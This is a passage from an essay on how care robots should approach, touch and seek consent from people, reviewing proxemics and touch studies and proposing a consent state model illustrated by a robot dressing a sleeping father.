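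A robot's gaze also affects how close people come, but the effect varies from person to person. When the PR2 pointed its head at people's faces instead of their legs, women kept further away and men came closer. In another laboratory experiment, people carried out two tasks with Wakamaru, a humanoid that was either likeable or unpleasant and either met their eyes or looked away. More eye contact made people keep further away only if they disliked the robot. Programming every robot to back off a little whenever it looks at someone would therefore be wrong for many people.

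There is fairly good evidence that people are less comfortable when a robot passes behind them than when it passes in front. IJsselsteijn (2021) and co-authors had robots drive past people who were standing still, at three distances and on all four sides, and asked them to rate their comfort from 1 to 7. Pepper, a humanoid tested with 20 people, averaged 5.47 when it passed in front and 4.19 when it passed behind. The difference was smaller for a plain transport vehicle tested with another 21 people, which averaged 5.36 in front and 4.87 behind. Some participants explained that they could hear the robot and feel the floor vibrate but couldn't see where it was going. They already knew a robot was nearby, whereas someone absorbed in a book might not notice one behind them at all. The effect is less clear among humans. Hecht (2019) and co-authors cite a study in which war veterans needed more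 space when someone came from behind, but healthy people did not.

Robot height has shown little effect on personal space, but studies have usually compared robots of 1.2 and 1.4 metres, which is a weak test. People might respond differently to a humanoid as tall as a man. Speed probably matters, and IJsselsteijn and co-authors cite early work in which people became uncomfortable with robots moving faster than a metre a second. However, they ran both of their own robots at 0.35 metres a second, so their results can't show how personal space changes with speed.

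People also choose a distance for practical reasons, and may stand where they think a robot can hear them best. Mead and Matarić asked 100 people to tell a robot called Bandit, by voice and pointing, which of four boxes to look at. They rigged the robot so that it understood only 40% of the instructions. For some people it failed equally often at every distance, and for others it did best around one particular distance. People in the second group then shifted their preferred conversation distance towards the place where they thought the robot worked best.

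### Discomfort as a cost

A robot that plans its own path needs this as a number for every spot in the room. A common choice is a bell-shaped curve (a Gaussian) centred on the person. If x is the distance in front of the person and y the distance to one side, both in metres, the discomfort is

D(x, y) = A × exp(−x²/2σ_x² − y²/2σ_y²)

A is the discomfort at the centre, and σ_x and σ_y set how quickly it fades with distance along each axis. The designer makes the curve asymmetric by using one value of σ_x in front of the person (positive x) and another behind (negative x).

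In this example, A = 1, σ_y = 0.5, and σ_x is 0.5 in front of the person but 0.8 behind, because people in the passing experiment liked the robot least when it was behind them. The discomfort D is exp(−0.64/0.5) = 0.28 at 80 centimetres straight ahead and exp(−0.64/1.28) = 0.61 at the same distance straight behind. The robot would have to stay 1.28 metres behind the person to bring the discomfort there down to 0.28.

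The planner then looks for the path with the lowest total of length plus w times the accumulated discomfort, where w is the number of extra metres the robot will travel to avoid one unit of discomfort. Suppose one route passes straight behind the father at 80 centimetres, and another passes in front of him at the same distance but is half a metre longer. The accumulated discomfort is 0.76 behind him and 0.35 in front. With w = 1, the detour adds 0.5 to the total and the lower discomfort removes only 0.41, so the robot goes behind him. With w = 2, the lower discomfort removes 0.82, so the robot goes in front. Experiments can inform the shape of the curve, but someone still has to choose w.

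IJsselsteijn and co-authors fitted an upside-down version of this curve to their comfort ratings. If a designer accepts a rating of 3.80, the zone to avoid is almost a circle, but for a rating of 5.55 it is larger and bulges out behind the person. They also describe an earlier planner that extends the curve in front, which makes sense for someone walking forwards, but their own participants stood still.

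The protective separation distance must be a fixed condition that every path meets, with discomfort used only to choose among the paths that meet it. If a designer treated this distance as another cost, the robot could plan a path straight through a person to avoid a long enough detour, because the cost function has a finite peak.

### Where a fixed radius fails

A small lift cabin is about 1.1 metres wide and 1.4 metres deep. If a person and a robot, each half a metre across, stand in opposite corners, their centres are only about 1.1 metres apart, so a robot that always keeps 1.2 metres away from people could never share that lift with anyone. People tolerate strangers at this distance in lifts, and often look at the door. That fits an old theory in psychology that people balance closeness against eye contact, reducing one when the other increases. A robot could copy them by standing still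 and turning its head away. It could also wait for the next lift, which might be more polite if someone else wants the space.

Leichtmann and colleagues had a factory robot approach people in a corridor, varying the size of the space and sometimes giving people a memory task. Neither change had a significant direct effect on how close people let the robot come. But people felt more tense and less in control in the smaller spaces and during the memory task, and those feelings were associated with larger distances. The researchers recommend that robots keep further away in stressful surroundings, though the evidence for this is indirect because the experiment didn't vary people's feelings directly. In a narrow corridor, where the robot has little room to give way, it may only be able to keep further away by waiting at the end until the person has come through.

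These results are hard to apply to wheelchair users, because everyone in the experiments by Walters and colleagues, Mead and Matarić, and IJsselsteijn was standing. A planner that centres its curve on the user's chest will bring the robot too near their feet, which may be 60 centimetres or more further forward. Wheelchair users also can't step aside, and a robot of ordinary height is above their eye level. The protective distance changes too, because some powered wheelchairs go faster than the 1.6 metres a second used in the formula.

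A minimum radius also stops a robot from handing anything over. The right distance for a handover may depend on the object, since few people would want to be handed scissors the same way as a cup. Oechsner et al. (2025) write that, to their knowledge, no one had systematically studied how the object being handed over affects the distance people prefer.

### When the robot is already on the body

When people wear robotic limbs, the distance between robot and wearer is always zero, so it can't be used to judge whether a movement intrudes. In *SRL Proxemics* (Zhou, Takashita and colleagues, 2026), 18 people each wore two robot arms on their backs, passed cups to and from the arms, and sorted snack packs with them. A hidden operator steered the arms with a rod. The participants made up rules for where the arms could go, tried them out and revised them.

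| Part of the body | Clearance people commonly wanted | Participants who treated it this way, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Head and face | An arm's length | 17 |
| Back, when the arm works behind it | An arm's length | 14 |
| Torso and waist | A palm's width, for brief and expected movements | 13 |
| Upper arm | A fist's width | 10 |
| Elbow | A fist's width, with no touching | 14 |
| Hands and forearms | A finger's width, or a brief touch during the task | 15 |

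A robot that followed these rules would measure its distance to each part of the body separately and compare it with that part's own limit. A robot hand 5 centimetres from the father's forearm may be acceptable, but the same hand 5 centimetres from his cheek is a serious intrusion. A planner that measures only the distance to the nearest point of the body would get 5 centimetres in both cases.

The way the arm moved also mattered. People preferred curved paths to a hand that came straight at the face, and wanted the hand to pause briefly before entering a sensitive area. Slowness alone did not reassure them. One participant said creeping made them nervous and it was better to "just do it and move away". Hovering without an obvious purpose also bothered people.

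Zhou and colleagues measured arousal through skin conductance, which rises with sweating. It rose most as the arm approached and less during the handover. On their standardised scale, the median response to an approach was 0.85 when the arm followed a fixed script and 0.25 when it followed the person's own rules. The rules made no significant difference in the other phases. People also trusted the arm more under their own rules (a median of 5.42 out of 7, compared with 4.18), even though they rated the scripted arm as more intelligent.

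This doesn't prove that control calmed them. People had just watched and refined the movements in their own rules, so they knew what to expect. The script also included occasional deliberate jolts and delays. The participants were mostly young and used to technology, and each had only one session of about an hour.

The neck shows why such rules can't replace safety limits. Thirteen of the 18 participants hardly minded a robot arm near it, and one explained that nothing touches the neck in normal work. Yet Behrens and Pliske had thought the neck muscle too dangerous for pain tests. Zhou and colleagues put the neck in their strictest zone, with the face, despite most participants' answers.

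To straighten a cardigan's collar, a robot has to bring its hands well within an arm's length of the wearer's face. Many of the participants would have let a robot come that close if they had asked it to and could stop it at once, but the father can't do either while he is asleep.

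## Kinds of touch: purpose, body part and who starts it

When the robot straightens the father's collar, its fingers brush the side of his neck. It could also stroke his neck to soothe him, with the same force, in the same place and at the same distance from his face. He might accept one touch and hate the other because they have different purposes, and who starts a touch can matter just as much.

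Functional touch, such as wiping an arm, is needed for a task. Affective touch, such as a comforting pat, is meant to express or cause a feeling. Nursing researchers have long drawn this distinction, though they usually call functional touch "instrumental". *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of 165 meetings between nurses and patients. Functional touch occurred in 78% of the meetings and affective touch in 42%, so at least a fifth included both.

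In another study they cite, older hospice patients disliked nurses' touches to the face, legs and shoulders. The patients were comfortable only with functional touches to the arm and shoulder. The shoulder is in both groups, so their comfort with being touched there seems to have depended on the purpose.

People who know the purpose of a touch can predict what will happen next. A robot that is washing an arm should stop when the arm is clean and has no reason to move on to the neck, whereas a comforting stroke has no obvious end. If the task needs doing, the person also gets something in return for the intrusion. Comforting touch between people usually presumes some closeness, which nobody has with a robot they have just met.

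If a good reason makes a touch acceptable, a robot's maker could be tempted to call any touch "cleaning". One safeguard is to ask whether the task would fail without the contact. Guiding the father's forearm into a sleeve passes this test, but leaving a hand on his shoulder once the sleeve is on does not, whatever reason the robot gives.

### One wipe, two reasons

In an experiment first reported in 2011, Chen and colleagues varied the purpose of a touch while keeping the touch itself the same. The 56 participants were 18 to 29 years old, half of them women, and most studied engineering. Each lay on a bed in a simulated hospital room with one forearm bare. They knew that a robot called Cody would act as a nurse, but not that it would touch them.

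Cody took about seven seconds to reach over and lower a flat, towel-covered hand onto the forearm. It wiped 14 centimetres along the arm and back, which took another seven seconds, and then withdrew. The controller's target force was between 1 and 3 newtons, and the average was 2.4.

The groups differed only in what Cody said and when. For half the participants, Cody gave cleaning as its reason: "I am going to rub your arm. I am going to clean you." For the others it said, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." Within each half, Cody spoke either before the touch, as a warning, or after it. There were four groups of 14, after the researchers excluded six people who misunderstood what the robot was doing.

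Afterwards, participants filled in two standard questionnaires about their emotional state and rated statements about the touch on a scale from 1 to 7. Sensors on two fingers tracked arousal through skin conductance.

Ten of the 28 people in the comforting groups agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch their arm, compared with one of 28 in the cleaning groups. People also rated the touch as more necessary when it was for cleaning (4.8, against 2.9 for comforting), although there is no sign that anyone's arm was dirty. Both differences remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing nine measures. The cleaning groups also reported less arousal, more enjoyment and more willingness to let the robot touch them again, but these differences were not significant after the correction. People who heard the comforting words felt no more reassured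 than people in the cleaning groups. Their average agreement with "I felt reassured" was 3.5, against 3.6 in the cleaning groups.

Half of the participants learned the reason for the touch only after the robot had removed its hand from their arm, and the researchers found no sign that purpose mattered less to them. People may therefore judge a touch in hindsight, once they know the reason for it. With only 14 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

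The cleaning script also described the touch, while the comforting script never mentioned it, so some of the effect may come from the explanation rather than the purpose. People in the comforting groups were somewhat more confused about why the robot was touching them (3.8, against 3.0), but the difference was not statistically significant. A comforting script that mentioned the touch, such as "I am going to stroke your arm to comfort you", would have helped to separate the two effects.

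Kemp, one of the researchers, argued in a Georgia Tech press release (2011) that roboticists had concentrated on making robots safe and effective, but also needed to think about how people interpret a robot's intentions.

### The warning that backfired

People who got a warning before the robot touched them reported more arousal, a less positive mood and a stronger wish that it had not touched them, although Chen and colleagues had expected people to prefer a warning. Only the difference in arousal remained significant after statistical correction. Yet 11 of the 28 people who got no warning wrote that they would have liked one.

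The most likely cause is the voice. Cody had been silent for at least two minutes before it spoke, and one participant described its voice as "thundering". Skin conductance rose by similar amounts at the robot's first action, whether it spoke or moved its arm. For people who heard nothing beforehand, the slowly approaching arm may have been enough warning. Half of the spoken "warnings" were also the comforting line, which doesn't indicate that a touch is coming. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a quiet "I'm going to take your left arm now", which is closer to what a nurse would say.

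A robot could also show where it is about to touch. *Mirror Skin* (Wagmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a display on the robot's surface. If the robot is about to touch someone's shoulder, a live image of that shoulder appears on its hand. In a virtual-reality test, 12 participants worked out the intended touch faster and more accurately from these images than from the robot's gestures and gaze. The display would help the father only if he were awake and looking at the robot's hand.

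### Later studies of purpose

No one appears to have directly replicated the forearm experiment. In the closest study, *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver* (Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo, 2022), 163 people watched videos online of a robot and a patient. In one scene the robot held the patient's wrist to take his temperature, and in another it patted his arm after he said he was worried about his migraines. Viewers rated the wrist hold 7.32 out of 9 for appropriateness and the pat 4.50. This fits the earlier result, but a hold and a pat are different movements, and the viewers were not touched themselves.

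Evidence on whether a robot's touch can comfort people is mixed. Willemse, Toet and van Erp had 39 people watch a scary film with Nao, a small humanoid that spoke soothing words. It also put a hand on some people's shoulders, but this had no significant benefit. In a similar later experiment with 67 people, the touch lowered heart rate and made people feel closer to the robot. Howcroft, Giannaccini and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, suggest that familiarity may explain the difference, because everyone in the later experiment had seen how the robot looked and moved before the film began. Their review of 11 systems that combine speech and touch also suggests that people respond better to warm, soft touch than to cold, rigid touch (Cody's hand was a 3D-printed paddle under a towel).

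*Humanoid Robot Touch May Influence Mood and Emotional Expression* (Nandi, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small humanoid called RoBoHoN stroked some people's hands with velvet while they talked about their worries for 20 minutes. It stroked at about six centimetres a second, a speed that suits the nerve fibres that respond to gentle stroking. The 16 people it touched did not differ significantly from the 14 it didn't. Negative moods did fall within the touched group, but a sample of 30 is too small to reliably detect even a medium-sized effect.

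### Who starts it

Touch is robot-initiated when the robot makes contact with the person and human-initiated when the person makes contact with the robot. Chen and colleagues add a category for touches where it is unclear who started, such as a handshake.

A robot that needs contact can still let the person be the one to make it. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 healthy adults aged 68 to 88, 21 of them women. Participants walked along a ten-metre hospital corridor with TIAGo Pro, a wheeled humanoid that an experimenter steered remotely. For each of the three kinds of contact, the robot held out an arm, asked the person to take it in a particular way, and waited until they had.

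| How they walked | Median force (N) | Trust in the robot (1–5) | Pleasantness of contact (1–5) | Overall rating (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 1.2 | 4.29 | – | 8.62 |
| Hand on the robot's wrist | 9.0 | 4.75 | 4.54 | 8.46 |
| Arms linked | 5.9 | 4.17 | 3.50 | 7.42 |
| Forearm resting on the robot's forearm | 14.3 | 4.46 | 4.54 | 8.92 |

Leven and colleagues conclude that older adults prefer gentle, stable touch to walking without contact. The overall ratings only weakly support this, since resting a forearm on the robot scored slightly higher than no contact and holding its wrist scored slightly lower. It is clearer that participants disliked linking arms with the robot. They found its arm uncomfortable and too rigid, and were often unsure where to put their own.

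The type of contact therefore mattered more than whether there was any. The most popular contact involved the most force and the least popular involved the least, so gentler contact was not necessarily more comfortable. The reading of 1.2 newtons without contact gives an idea of the measurement error. All the participants could walk unaided, so people who need an arm to lean on might judge these contacts differently.

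Starting a hug is different from controlling it. Alexis Block, Katherine Kuchenbecker and their co-authors proposed six rules for a hugging robot. It should be soft, warm and about the size of a person. It should also see the person coming, fit its embrace to their size and position, and reliably let go when they want the hug to end.

Their robot, HuggieBot, has an inflatable torso that detects when someone holds, rubs, pats or squeezes it. The robot asks, "Can I have a hug, please?", and lets the person begin. Howcroft and colleagues summarise tests with groups of 32 and 16 people, who liked quick responses, gentle squeezes and small variations in how the robot touched them. They disliked slow arms, awkward hand placement and having to press a button to start the hug.

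The rule about letting go matters even more for dressing than for hugging, because the father has one arm in a sleeve that the robot is holding. If he pulls back, the robot has to loosen its grip on the cloth as well as on him.

### Where people touch people, and where they touch robots

Suvilehto and co-authors mapped where people allow others to touch them. In *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot*, Ren, Eldardeer and colleagues (2026) summarise the main finding, which is that the permitted area grows in proportion to emotional closeness. Even strangers may generally touch the hands and arms, while the torso is usually more restricted.

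Ren and colleagues then asked participants to express eight feelings or messages, such as love, anger and gratitude, by touching iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. The 30 people in the final analysis mostly touched the upper arms, torso and hands, and nobody touched the pelvis or buttocks. They touched the torso more than the maps of touch between people would suggest, but they sat facing a standing robot, which put its chest within easy reach and its legs further away.

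Comfort with touch also varied with how people saw their relationship with the robot. Those who described iCub as a "stranger" after the session rated their comfort in touching it at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 81 for everyone else. This doesn't show that the label caused the discomfort, since people who disliked touching the robot may have been more inclined to call it a stranger.

Li, Ju and Reeves asked ten students to touch or point to parts of a small humanoid robot. The students' skin conductance rose more when they touched the robot's buttocks or genital area than when they touched its hands or feet. When they only pointed, the body part made no difference.

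People also touch robots for reasons that don't fit either definition well. In *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human–Robot Interaction*, Crowder, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 12 people in a virtual living room with a humanoid called Reachy. The participants had to get its attention, stop it from rolling over a puzzle, make it move aside, correct its sorting of coloured balls, and thank it for a cake. The researchers identified nine recurring gestures. A tap for attention conveys a message but needn't express a feeling, and saying "excuse me" would often have worked as well.

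How a robot reacts just before contact also affects how people rate it. Lehmann and Hoffmann (2022), in *Hey, robot! An investigation of getting robot's attention through touch*, describe an experiment by Shiomi and co-authors in which people reached towards the face of a female android. The android turned its head towards them when their hand was 45 centimetres away, when it was 20 centimetres away, or only after contact. People rated the reaction at 20 centimetres best.

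Twenty centimetres would be a poor limit for a robot's hand approaching a person's face, because people were judging when the android's reaction seemed right, not when they would feel uncomfortable themselves. Most of the people who wore robot arms in the study by Zhou and colleagues wanted an arm's length of clearance around the head. Even if people do flinch at about 20 centimetres, the robot's hand could cover that distance between two of the planning model's camera frames.

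Studies of people touching robots generally provide little evidence about where robots may touch people. The person chooses where and how hard to touch and can stop at any time, and the robot has no sense of modesty. For example, people readily touch iCub's chest, but this doesn't show that iCub may touch people's chests. The studies do suggest that people apply some of the norms for human bodies to robots, and that the perceived relationship matters.

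Hands and arms are a sensible default for a robot's touch, mainly because people generally accept touch there from other people and several robots have touched people there in experiments without trouble. The systems that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed mostly touched people's hands, arms, shoulders and upper backs. A robot that washes or dresses people will also have to touch parts of the body for which there is much less evidence.

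### Touch as persuasion

Laura Hoffmann and Nicole Krämer had a Nao robot chat with students as a counsellor and lightly tap the backs of some students' hands. Nobody pulled away, and the students it touched were more likely to comply when the robot urged them to show interest in a particular course, according to Scimex's *In these lonely times, the touch of a robot hand*. They also felt better afterwards, but they rated the robot and the conversation no more favourably than the other students did, so the touch apparently didn't work by making them like the robot more. In Science Focus' *Future counsellor robots could comfort humans with a simple pat*, the researchers suggest that longer and more complex touching might increase compliance further.

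Other experiments found similar effects. Chen and colleagues describe one by Nakagawa and co-authors in which people kept at a dull task for longer when a small robot stroked their hand. Howcroft and colleagues report that 30 students disclosed more about themselves in a simulated counselling session when the humanoid robot Pepper held their hand. In an online study with 332 people, viewers judged a robot's harsh words to a person as fairer if the robot also patted the person on the back. These encounters were all short, so they don't show what happens when the same robot touches the same person every day.

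### "Allow functional touch, forbid affective touch"

A simple rule that allows care robots functional touch but forbids affective touch has problems in three ordinary cases. The forearm experiment seems to support the rule, which would be easy to explain to staff and families and would rule out a robot that strokes people uninvited.

Suppose the father wakes with one arm in the cardigan, gets frightened and tries to stand up. The robot puts a hand under his forearm. This steadies him and may also calm him, so the touch is functional and affective, and the rule both allows and forbids it. It is sensible to allow the touch, because he might fall without it.

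If he is frightened but still firmly in his chair, no task requires a touch, and the rule forbids one. The rule is probably right here, because the film experiments had mixed results on whether a hand on the shoulder helps, and those participants were afraid of a film, whereas he may be afraid of the robot. The robot could let go of the sleeve, move back and hold out an arm for him to take if he wants.

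The two halves of the rule treat handshakes differently. No task requires a handshake, so a robot limited to functional touch has to refuse one. But a ban on affective touch doesn't cover a handshake that is just a greeting, with no particular feeling behind it. Refusing an offered hand would often be rude, although customs differ about who shakes hands with whom.

A handshake intrudes little because the other person has to complete it. In an experiment that Howcroft and colleagues describe, Pepper offered 50 students handshakes, hugs and other greetings. The students responded with touch much more often when the robot invited them with words as well as gestures, but they didn't like it any better. A robot could therefore offer a hand and wait, as TIAGo Pro did with its arm.

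The rule is most dangerous when a robot pats someone to get them to comply. Suppose the father doesn't want his evening tablets, and the robot pats his hand while asking again. The pat fails the test of whether the task needs it, because he can swallow a tablet without it. The robot's maker could still call it functional on the grounds that it helps to get the tablets taken. But if it works, it does so by making him more willing for a reason unrelated to the tablets. This could be acceptable if he had asked for encouragement, for example during tedious exercises after a stroke, but his agreement to be dressed doesn't cover it.

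While a robot is waiting for an answer to a request, it should make only the contact that its current task needs. This rule would work better than a ban on all touch during requests, because a robot has to hold the sleeve while it asks the father to raise his arm. The program that runs the robot tracks when it has made a request and which step of the task it is on, so a developer could use a record of the robot's speech and contacts to check whether it followed the rule. The developer would still have to decide which contacts each step needs.

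## Consent to being touched by a robot

Consent is a person's willingness to permit a particular contact, and it can be missing even when the person does everything the robot asks. If a robot pats a man's hand until he swallows his tablets, his compliance doesn't show that he consented to the patting.

Consent to contact is separate from comfort with it. Someone who hates needles can consent to an injection, and someone may enjoy a shoulder rub they never agreed to. Consent is also separate from habituation, the fading of a reaction through repetition. The people who let a factory robot come closer as they got used to it had not agreed to anything new.

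Accepting a robot's terms of use is an agreement with a company, usually made by the buyer before the robot has touched anyone. In the cardigan case, the buyer was probably the daughter. A therapist quoted in *Therapeutic Touch in the Human Validation Process Model* (2026) similarly says that a client who has signed paperwork hasn't given "a pass for the therapist to do whatever they want".

### What consent changes

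People generally dislike a robot approaching from behind, but they would want it to do so to push them out of the path of a car. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, use this example to argue that findings about people's preferences won't carry over to new situations unless researchers also study consent. They take their categories from the law of torts, which are wrongs a victim can sue over. They quote the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who wrote that consent can turn "trespass into a dinner party, a battery into a boxing match".

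| Kind of consent | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | The person is willing | A diner tells the waiter to take the plate |
| Apparent | The person isn't willing, but the other party reasonably believes they are | A nurse takes the blood pressure of a patient who, unknown to her, hates being touched |
| Presumed | Nobody has agreed, but the person would probably say yes if asked | A passer-by pushes a child out of the way of traffic and breaks the child's arm |
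| Constructive | A reasonable person would agree, even if this one objects | A police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident |

Actual consent can be explicit, stated in words, or implicit, inferred from what the person does. For example, a head waiter steps up to a guest and says "may I?", the guest holds out his arms, and the waiter takes off the guest's coat, though neither has mentioned it. The same gesture would not be consent to a pat-down by the waiter, although it would be at airport security.

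Only actual consent stops a touch from being wrong. Sarathy and colleagues treat apparent consent as an excuse for a touch that is still wrong, and the excuse no longer applies once whoever does the touching knows that the person doesn't actually consent. A stranger who shakes the hand of someone who hates handshakes has this excuse, but a colleague who knows about the dislike doesn't. A robot that stores what people tell it will therefore have this excuse less often than a stranger.

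They also describe reluctant consent, as when a taxi passenger says nothing while the driver goes through a part of town that she associates with a past trauma. Her silence might protect the driver in court, but a considerate driver would notice her closed eyes and offer another route.

Constructive consent is consent in name only, because it overrides an actual refusal. A household robot should never rely on it, because the robot has no public authority like that of a police officer, who is accountable for using it.

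### Conditions a robot could check

The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty on medicine, requires free and informed consent before any health intervention. As quoted in *Consent and Complications in Health Care* (2023), it also requires that people first be told the intervention's purpose, nature and risks, and it allows them to withdraw consent at any time. Similar conditions make sense when a robot helps someone put on a cardigan, even though that is not a medical intervention.

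Permission should come from the person the robot will touch, who must be able to understand the question and free to refuse. A robot can check whether the person is awake and whether their answer fits the question. A human carer should judge whether someone with a failing memory can make a decision, and could record the result for the robot.

Permission also has to specify a region of the body and a purpose. In a trial described in *Participant Experiences of Therapeutic Touch in Psilocybin‐Assisted Therapy* (2026), therapists agreed not to touch participants between the neck and the knees, except on the arms. One participant said the clear guidelines made her feel very safe. Another complained of "excruciating carefulness", and some saw no need to discuss whether they would prefer a held hand or a rubbed shoulder. A robot could ask once for permission to do a whole task and touch the regions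 it involves, then ask again only if it needs to touch somewhere else. The permission would end with the task, unless the person has said it also applies the next day.

To consent to a robot's touch, a person needs to know who or what is steering the robot, where it will touch them and how they can stop it. Telling them this is not the same as asking for their consent. A spoken warning or the skin display proposed by Wagmann and colleagues could indicate where the robot's hand is going, but the person has a chance to answer only if the robot waits.

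*Signalling Standards for Progress* (2021), which is about patients' data, distinguishes consent given by an unambiguous act from consent inferred from conduct that merely comes without an objection. It traces implied consent to *O'Brien v Cunard*, a nineteenth-century Massachusetts case about a vaccination, in which the court considered the whole situation, including the patient's outward behaviour and lack of objection. The RCN, a British nursing union and professional body, accepts both kinds of signal. Its examples include a patient who holds out her arm for the blood pressure cuff and a man who chats about football while a carer washes him. A robot should wait for an act like holding out an arm, because someone who keeps chatting may be too polite or nervous to object.

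A developer could turn these conditions into four states.

| State | What the robot may do | Signals that change the state |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked | Ask from a distance, without touching | A clear yes leads to *granted* and a no to *withdrawn*. Silence or "not yet" changes nothing |
| Granted | Touch the agreed regions for the agreed purpose | A flinch, "wait", closed eyes or a need to touch somewhere new leads to *paused*. "Stop" or a push leads to *withdrawn*. The end of the task leads back to *not asked* |
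| Paused | Keep still, support only what would otherwise fall, and ask | "Go on" leads to *granted*. A no, or ten seconds without an answer, leads to *withdrawn* |
| Withdrawn | Let go safely and move back | If the person brings it up again, or after a few hours, the state returns to *not asked* |

The person can also attach a condition, such as "only if you stay off my neck", which removes a region from the permission.

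The diagram deliberately makes permission easier to lose than to get. If the robot mistakes a cough for a flinch, it wastes a few seconds, whereas a missed "stop" means that it is handling someone against their will. Letting go also takes some care. If the father says "stop" while he is leaning on the robot's arm, it has to help him back into the chair first. (The reflexes that end a contact within milliseconds are a separate matter.)

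### How nurses handle permission

Nurses often give care without consent. *Using consentless practices on medical wards* (Björk, Juth and Godskesen, 2026) reports on group interviews with 37 staff, mostly nurses, at two Swedish hospitals. Participants said that they and their colleagues did this "all the time", usually to patients who couldn't decide for themselves but sometimes to patients who could. One nurse said it often worked better to announce "here is what we'll do" than to ask. Others described hiding medicine in food or exaggerating the risks of refusing. One patient had agreed only to use deodorant, but a member of staff handed the patient the shower head to hold "for a second", then coaxed the patient into a shower.

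Staff also came back after a refusal and asked again, since a patient who is sad at eight in the morning may refuse everything and feel differently at noon. But they found it hard to tell whether patients who finally agreed had changed their minds or just wanted the nagging to stop. The interviews show that these practices exist on the wards, but can't show how common they are.

*The Role of the Nurse in Informed Consent to Treatments* (2021) summarises an earlier study by Aveyard, in which many nurses took the absence of an objection as consent to routine care. The RCN warns that patients sometimes do what nurses ask because they see nurses as authority figures.

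People receiving care want more say in how they are touched. O'Lynn and Krautscheid (2011), in *How Should I Touch You?*, asked 24 American adults how nurses should touch private parts of the body. "Don't touch me without telling me," said one. Another described a nurse who announced a bath, pulled back the blankets and started washing her. The patient was angry despite the announcement because she wanted the option of washing herself. The sample was small and came from one university and two churches, and 14 of the 24 had never received such care.

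A robot that imitated experienced ward staff would learn some of these tricks along with their skill, and it could keep asking indefinitely. The diagram therefore has a separate state for *withdrawn*, which lets the robot offer again at noon but not every five minutes. A developer could also cap the number of offers in a day.

### "Permissible if and only if the person has agreed"

The diagram might suggest that contact is permissible if and only if the person has agreed to it. The argument for this principle has five premises.

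1. People have authority over who touches their bodies.
2. Touching someone without their agreement overrides that authority.
3. Nothing else can justify overriding it.
4. Someone who agrees to a contact gives up their own complaint against it.
5. There is no other reason to forbid a contact that the person has agreed to.

Premises 1 to 3 make agreement necessary, and premises 4 and 5 make it sufficient. Premise 1 is hard to deny for adults who can decide for themselves. Premise 4 holds only if the agreement is free, informed and given by someone able to make the decision. Premise 5 is false. Sarathy and colleagues cite Massachusetts cases in which consent was no defence to assault and battery with a dangerous weapon. Similarly, the robot should keep its force limits even if the father tells it to pull as hard as it likes.

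A fall is the clearest counterexample to premise 3. If the father starts to topple, there is no time to ask, and the robot should catch him even if its grip leaves a bruise. The people O'Lynn and Krautscheid interviewed cared a great deal about permission, but they agreed that in an emergency a nurse should "do whatever". This exception assumes that the person would want the help, so it doesn't apply if the robot knows he wouldn't. A household can avoid most of this guessing by having the robot ask him on the first day whether it may catch him if he falls.

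If a person with advanced dementia agrees to be touched, their yes may not count, because they can't follow what the robot is proposing. But somebody has to wash them, so touching them may be acceptable even without their agreement. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets carers act in the best interests of someone who can't make the decision. In Sweden, according to Björk and colleagues, treating physical illness without valid consent is generally illegal, and nobody else can consent on the patient's behalf. Staff there still treat these patients without valid consent every day, because leaving them untreated would be far worse.

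A robot can still respond when someone who can't legally consent refuses to be touched. For example, a woman can be terrified of a bath even if she can't weigh up the reasons for having one. If she pulls away, the robot should pause and call a human carer, who can decide whether the bath matters enough to continue.

A young child's agreement or refusal doesn't settle whether a robot may touch her. If a four-year-old asks a robot to swing her round by the arms, her asking doesn't make it all right. If she refuses to have sun cream put on, a parent may overrule her, but that doesn't mean the parent may have a robot hold her still. It would be better for the parent to hold her.

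When a robot brushes a visitor's sleeve in a narrow hallway, the visitor hasn't agreed to the contact, but it is hardly a wrong. Open Casebook's *Assault and Battery* calls such contact the "rough and tumble of daily life". People put up with being jostled partly because they can't get about without it, and partly because they jostle others in turn. The second reason doesn't apply to a robot, which gains nothing from other people's tolerance and isn't inconvenienced by waiting. A robot should therefore accept brushing against someone when it can't be avoided, but it shouldn't squeeze past people just to save three seconds.

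A better rule is that a robot normally needs a person's valid agreement to touch them, and that some limits apply even when the person agrees. Agreement isn't required in an emergency if the robot knows of no refusal, for necessary care that a responsible human has authorised under local law, or for trivial contact that the robot couldn't reasonably avoid.

### The sleeping father

The daughter's order gives the robot a task, but the state is still *not asked*. She can tell the robot that her father gets cold and has never refused the cardigan from her. This is useful evidence of what he would want, but if he can make his own decisions, she can't consent for him.

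None of the kinds of consent fits very well while he is asleep. He would have given actual consent if he had said earlier, "If I nod off, put my cardigan on me", and had meant the robot. He isn't giving apparent consent, because the robot can see that he is asleep and can't believe he is willing. The case for presumed consent is stronger, since he would quite likely say yes, but the robot could easily wake him and ask, and a chilly room is not an emergency. At most, the robot can presume consent to tap his shoulder to wake him, much as a stranger can presume consent to tap someone's shoulder to ask for directions.

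The robot should therefore turn up the heating and let him sleep. It can speak to him when he wakes by himself, or sooner if the room is getting dangerously cold, from a couple of metres away where he can see it. It tells him that his daughter suggested the cardigan, that the robot would hold his arms and shoulders, and that he can say "stop" at any time.

Suppose he says, "Fine, but leave my neck alone." The robot may now guide his arms into the sleeves, but he has to straighten the collar himself. He dozes off again with one arm in. The robot pauses and quietly asks whether to go on. When he doesn't answer, it lets go of the other sleeve and moves back. If the daughter then sends a message telling it to finish the job, it still doesn't have his consent. If a remote operator takes over, the robot has to ask again even if he is awake, because he agreed to be touched by a machine that was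 running on its own.

Under this rule, the robot leaves a man asleep with his cardigan half on, which his daughter would never have done. This is a real drawback, but he can avoid it next time by giving the robot standing permission to touch him while he sleeps. Because he can't say "stop" in his sleep, that permission should cover only the light contact he has specifically described.

### Battery

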